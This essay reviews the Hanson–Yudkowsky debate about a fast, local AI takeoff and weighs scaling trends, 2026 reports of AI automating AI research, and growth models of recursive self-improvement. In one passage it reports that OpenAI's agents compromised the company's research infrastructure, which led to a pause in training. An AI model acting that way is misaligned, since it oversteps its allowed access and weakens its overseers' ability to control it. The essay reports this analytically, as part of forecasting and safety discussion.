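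Defenders of Yudkowsky can also point out that a trained language model runs on a laptop, because using a model takes far less compute than training it. One commenter observed that some models with 13 billion parameters matched previous-generation models ten times their size. Both points partly support the idea that thinking can take little compute once the right algorithm exists. But developers needed large computers to find the weights, and the small models of 2023 were a long way from a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop, since they were well below human ability and did not keep learning as they ran.

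Yudkowsky has since attributed the dependence on compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science", meaning that better thinkers would have needed less hardware. That may be true, and a future AI researcher might prove it. But his emphasis on algorithms was still wrong as a forecast of what human researchers would do after 2008.

### Human content and big insights

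1a3orn declined to name a winner on human content. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, favours Yudkowsky. But DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a much more complicated game with hidden information, needed human games to get started. Language models depend much more heavily on human writing, and their developers work hard on choosing the mix of text. 1a3orn counted 18 authors credited for data in the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model, more than for architecture but fewer than for computing infrastructure. If language models are a better guide to future AI than Go programs are, Hanson has a small advantage.

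A commenter, Algon_33 on Twitter, thought this was too generous to Hanson. The commenter argued that Hanson's praise of Cyc suggests he expected intelligence to require a lot of custom engineering for different skills, and that he would hardly have predicted success from a simple architecture, next-word prediction and a lot of compute. 1a3orn replied that this could easily be another point for Yudkowsky, but that the question was too poorly defined to decide.

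The objection is good, because Hanson made two claims about content. He said that an AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge, as the language models of 2023 did. But he also said that people would first have to enter much of it by hand, and instead a fairly simple network absorbed it from raw text. That is much closer to what Yudkowsky thought a good architecture could do.

The disagreement about insights is similarly hard to score. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson's many small insights over Yudkowsky's ten or so big ones, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had attributed GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. One commenter answered that the transformer's central idea is very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years with very simple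 code.

1a3orn admitted to being confused about this and suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been too. Hanson does well if the prediction is that many people will make small improvements over a long time, while Yudkowsky does better if it is that the finished system will have an elegant design. A machine based on a few insights can also be very complicated, as rockets are.

### How the verdict depends on counting

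1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better than Yudkowsky", but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. If each of the five easier calls counts once, Hanson wins three to two. If Cyc counts double, they tie at three, though 1a3orn thought it would be odd to give Cyc more weight than compute. If compute also counts double, Hanson wins four to three.

Smaller scoring choices affect the result just as much. The questions about sharing content and sharing improvements overlap a lot, and counting them as one gives a two-two tie. If we keep them separate but give Yudkowsky the disputed question about content, he wins three to two. A margin that changes this easily is weak evidence about whose general outlook was better.

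The score also depends on which questions are chosen. One commenter was willing to judge only a few, where they thought one man had been basically right and the other clearly wrong. They gave Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson one on the importance of compute, heavy capital investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. Timelines are not among 1a3orn's five easier calls, and adding them would tie the score.

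Christiano had been especially critical of Hanson's timelines in 2022, in the discussion under Jotto999's post. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in twenty years, and projected those rates forward to reach a date centuries away. One researcher, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress on reasoning by analogy. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used, and it got nine right. Each puzzle shows a change to one string of letters and asks for the same change to another. He thought the same survey would now produce much higher percentages.

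Christiano judged Yudkowsky's outlook better overall, but still didn't think he had clearly won. Christiano found the idea of about nine people taking over the world with AI even less plausible than in 2008, because AI projects by then cost billions of dollars. The commenter habryka, one of LessWrong's developers, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3. habryka expected teams of ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later, Zack_M_Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. habryka accepted this as evidence against the prediction, and had become less confident in it more generally.

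Effective altruists had a similar argument in June 2022. A critic of Yudkowsky's record granted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on systems with many separate modules, but defended mainly his general view that compute and content matter. A defender of Yudkowsky was amazed that anyone could see a decade of deep learning as a strong vindication of Hanson. Both sides agreed that Hanson had got important specifics wrong, so their positions are closer than they sound.

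1a3orn also drew a lesson about method. Hanson had used tested economic ideas to suggest, correctly, that AI designs would converge and that projects would benefit from one another's advances. Yudkowsky had reasoned about compute from human evolution and brain size, and was mostly wrong. The comparison favours Hanson's method on those questions. But Hanson also extrapolated from past experience when he estimated that human-level AI was centuries away, so he made a large error despite preferring tested methods.

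### Predictions too vague to score

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* raises a more basic objection, which applies to any score of this debate. A track record needs forecasts that were made in advance, with probabilities attached, and that are clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true. There must also be enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson meets none of these conditions. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls.

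Some readers thought this was unfair. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that Yudkowsky had not said he had a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky replied with an example of what he counted as a successful prediction. In April 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for an early form of general AI about five years closer, and he asked publicly what their forecast would look like three years later. He meant that it would move again, and within a month it did.

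Another commenter, Eli Tyre, answered that if the forecast had not changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten it. The same problem affects 1a3orn's test to some extent. Zack_M_Davis had warned that explaining why an outcome fits one's views is not much harder than justifying the views themselves. A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after its date has passed.

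Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one proper bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, though Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise.

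## Whether scaling and AI-assisted research bear out either side

The main claim is that takeoff will be fast, its gains will stay inside one project, and self-improvement will drive it. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from scaling, which bears on the first two parts. In 2026, AI began to do a measurable share of the research at the companies that build it, so people can now start to test the third part.

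### Two readings of scaling

The progress of the past decade looks little like the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. It has taken large firms, billions of dollars and a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, found that the best models had gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training gained only 6 points a year, so one change of method more than doubled the pace. Many people conclude that the basement scenario was wrong.

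Others think scaling has only led up to a takeoff that is still to come. Yudkowsky has leaned this way since 2021, when he conceded that scaling alone might carry AI somewhat past the human level. Steady progress is little evidence against this version, which expects no explosion until an AI can improve itself without help. But it does abandon the scenario of a small project in a basement, since a system that needs a data centre worth billions of dollars has owners, competitors and many people watching it.

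Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way the brain does, rejects both views. In June 2025 he argued that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that something close to the basement scenario will happen after a switch to a very different kind of learning algorithm. His main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units that he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, and nobody yet knows how it works.

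Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once the new method is plainly relevant to general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years. He argues that a language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but then has trouble going beyond what people know. A system that learns from scratch must reach human level on its own, and he thinks whatever got it there will take it further with little extra work, so its developers would be nearly finished by the time it did anything impressive.

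Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, expects a fast, local takeoff, but attributes it to a cause that doesn't require self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI's skill at AI research, because an AI that good at research would already be past the critical point.

One commenter gave about a 3% chance to a narrow version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a common data-centre chip) builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The team must do this before any larger group creates powerful AI, and the other groups must not be deliberately holding back. The commenter gave about a 10% chance to a broader possibility, that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress would arrive before AI could fully automate AI research.

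The same commenter did not think events had refuted the basement scenario. Its believers had predicted almost nothing about early investment, while gradualists had predicted a lot of it, so the investment boom shifts the odds only modestly, by roughly two to one in the gradualists' favour. A 50% credence in the scenario should fall to 33%, and a 90% credence to 82%.

Another commenter disputed the hardware estimate. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and if each one counts very roughly as a parameter, storing them takes about 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card holds. A third commenter asked why anyone should expect the discovery soon, when neuroscientists have looked for so long. The reply was that experiments have become cheap, since a training run with about as much calculation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. Cheap experiments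 make the discovery more likely, but they also let many groups join the search, so they are a weaker reason to expect one group to get far ahead.

Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a code library or a search engine. Events have already tested this prediction.

### AI that does AI research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation.

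OpenAI gave newer success rates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

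*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own progress, describes a similar change. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These figures overturn a premise of Hanson's 2022 assessment, that the models had done "basically zero" self-improvement. He had inferred that progress was not taking the form a FOOM requires, which is harder to maintain now that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the agents of 2026 do not clearly meet the condition he set in 2023, high competence at designing and testing new architectures. They do a lot of the building and testing, but people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. OpenAI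 found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

This is one reason why the events of 2026 are not yet a FOOM. Another is that the agents still need human help. In the months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks took at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, partly because compute limits how many ideas researchers can try. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company still describes humans as central to AI development.

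People can also still interrupt the work. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power for training models of that class fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. This offset about 85% of the drop, so restricting one model hardly reduced the total amount of training.

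For now, AI-assisted research most closely matches an idea from the earlier debate that Hanson's reader suggested in 2022, a FOOM with human help. Whether it can become the kind of FOOM Yudkowsky described depends on what happens as humans do less of the work.

### Whether the loop would speed up

Suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how many automated researchers a fixed set of chips can run. Suppose A is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. To double A, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But there are now twice as many automated researchers, so research effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

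| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1.4 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At exactly 1 it is exponential, which is what Hanson said economic loops had nearly always produced. Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor involved the same kind of threshold, but in 2008 nobody had tried to measure which side of the threshold AI research was on.

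The estimates now lean towards acceleration, but they are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. For two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The value is lower for computer chess, which has the best data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15.

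Chan and colleagues calculate what the higher estimates would mean, using a model that also lets the value of extra researchers rise or fall as more work at once. With average values from the three subfields, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That result depends partly on their averages, in which, unusually, twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. In the standard growth model that Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, they make progress at most twice as fast, because people duplicate one another's work. If we assume exactly twice as fast and keep r at about 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. Both versions are much slower than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", though they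 fit within the two years he said his argument could survive.

Ord identifies another limit on speed, the time each trip round the loop takes. An improved AI can't help until somebody has built it. As long as that delay stays fixed, abilities can grow very fast but can't become infinite at a finite date, as they did in Yudkowsky's 2008 toy equation, which had no delay. Large training runs can now take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training, but a FOOM within hours would need an AI that could improve itself without another long run.

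The simple arithmetic also leaves out compute. Researchers have to test ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however many automated researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far extra research labour can replace experimental compute. In their baseline model it replaces compute easily. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, it could hardly replace compute at all, and the loop would stall. Which result holds depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale, and so far the evidence is mixed. The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the gains attributed to software may have needed bigger computers.

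Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they put the actual increase at roughly 9% since the arrival of coding agents. That is about 60% of the threshold, and the loop appears to be getting stronger.

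Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model needs two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that procedure to zero, the total compute needed for training only halves. This resembles Hanson's comparison of minds with cities. Two economists who worked on the paper nevertheless wrote in a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

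### Whether the gains would stay local

An r above 1 does not determine who gets the gains, because the same equation can describe one laboratory that keeps its software to itself or a whole industry that shares it. If the industry shares its software, the result looks like Hanson's forecast of a world that speeds up together, but a leader that keeps its software private may pull away as Yudkowsky expected.

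So far, no laboratory has publicly shown a clear lead over the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported steep rises during 2026 in the research work their AI completes with little or no human help. The two companies measure different things, so their figures can't show which is ahead, but it seems fair to infer that neither is alone in having the feedback loop.

Both firms also have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, so outsiders can't see how large the real gap is. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, and could automate a lot of their work before anyone outside knew. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. One estimate from May 2026 put them four months behind the best closed models.

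Four months is a short lead by the standards of the debate, in which Hanson allowed for a lead of about a year in a race to build ems. But a lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI progress became ten times faster and the followers stayed four months behind, the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Ord concludes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

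The followers might not stay four months behind, because they would have automated researchers too. They could also train on the leader's outputs, as developers already do. But they couldn't do this if the leader kept its best model for internal use, so secrecy could matter more in a fast takeoff than it has during the years of scaling.

Automated research may also weaken the argument Hanson drew from Engelbart's failure, that one project can't supply all the small insights it needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. A firm with that many automated researchers might supply most of the small insights itself, though it would still need enough compute to test them. This is an inference from their estimate, and it resembles Shulman's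 argument about the first project with cheap ems.

The evidence so far favors Hanson on locality, since at least two firms are automating their research at the same time and developers of open-weight models are only months behind. But humans were still doing most of the research during this period, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Current forecasts

Informed people still disagree about whether AI improving AI will lead to explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, that found a median estimate of 20% for the chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, human-level AI). This isn't directly comparable to the less than 1% chance Hanson once gave to a sudden local jump, because explosive growth could involve several firms. In September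 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that developers might fully automate AI research within a few years and that this might set off an intelligence explosion. They calculate that, if recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete several-month research projects by mid-2028.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Using the model that Cunningham and colleagues built, Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures of 9% and 15% imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The difference shows how little anyone outside the laboratories knows about how much a better model speeds up research, which is the most important number.

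Naam thinks benchmarks make AI look much better at research than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared forecasts with companies' internal data on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times greater than OpenAI's data and 41 times greater than Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 110. These gaps are strong evidence against the forecasts, but a feedback loop that starts out weak can still strengthen quickly, and OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October. Naam's better evidence is that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than the forecasts had predicted.
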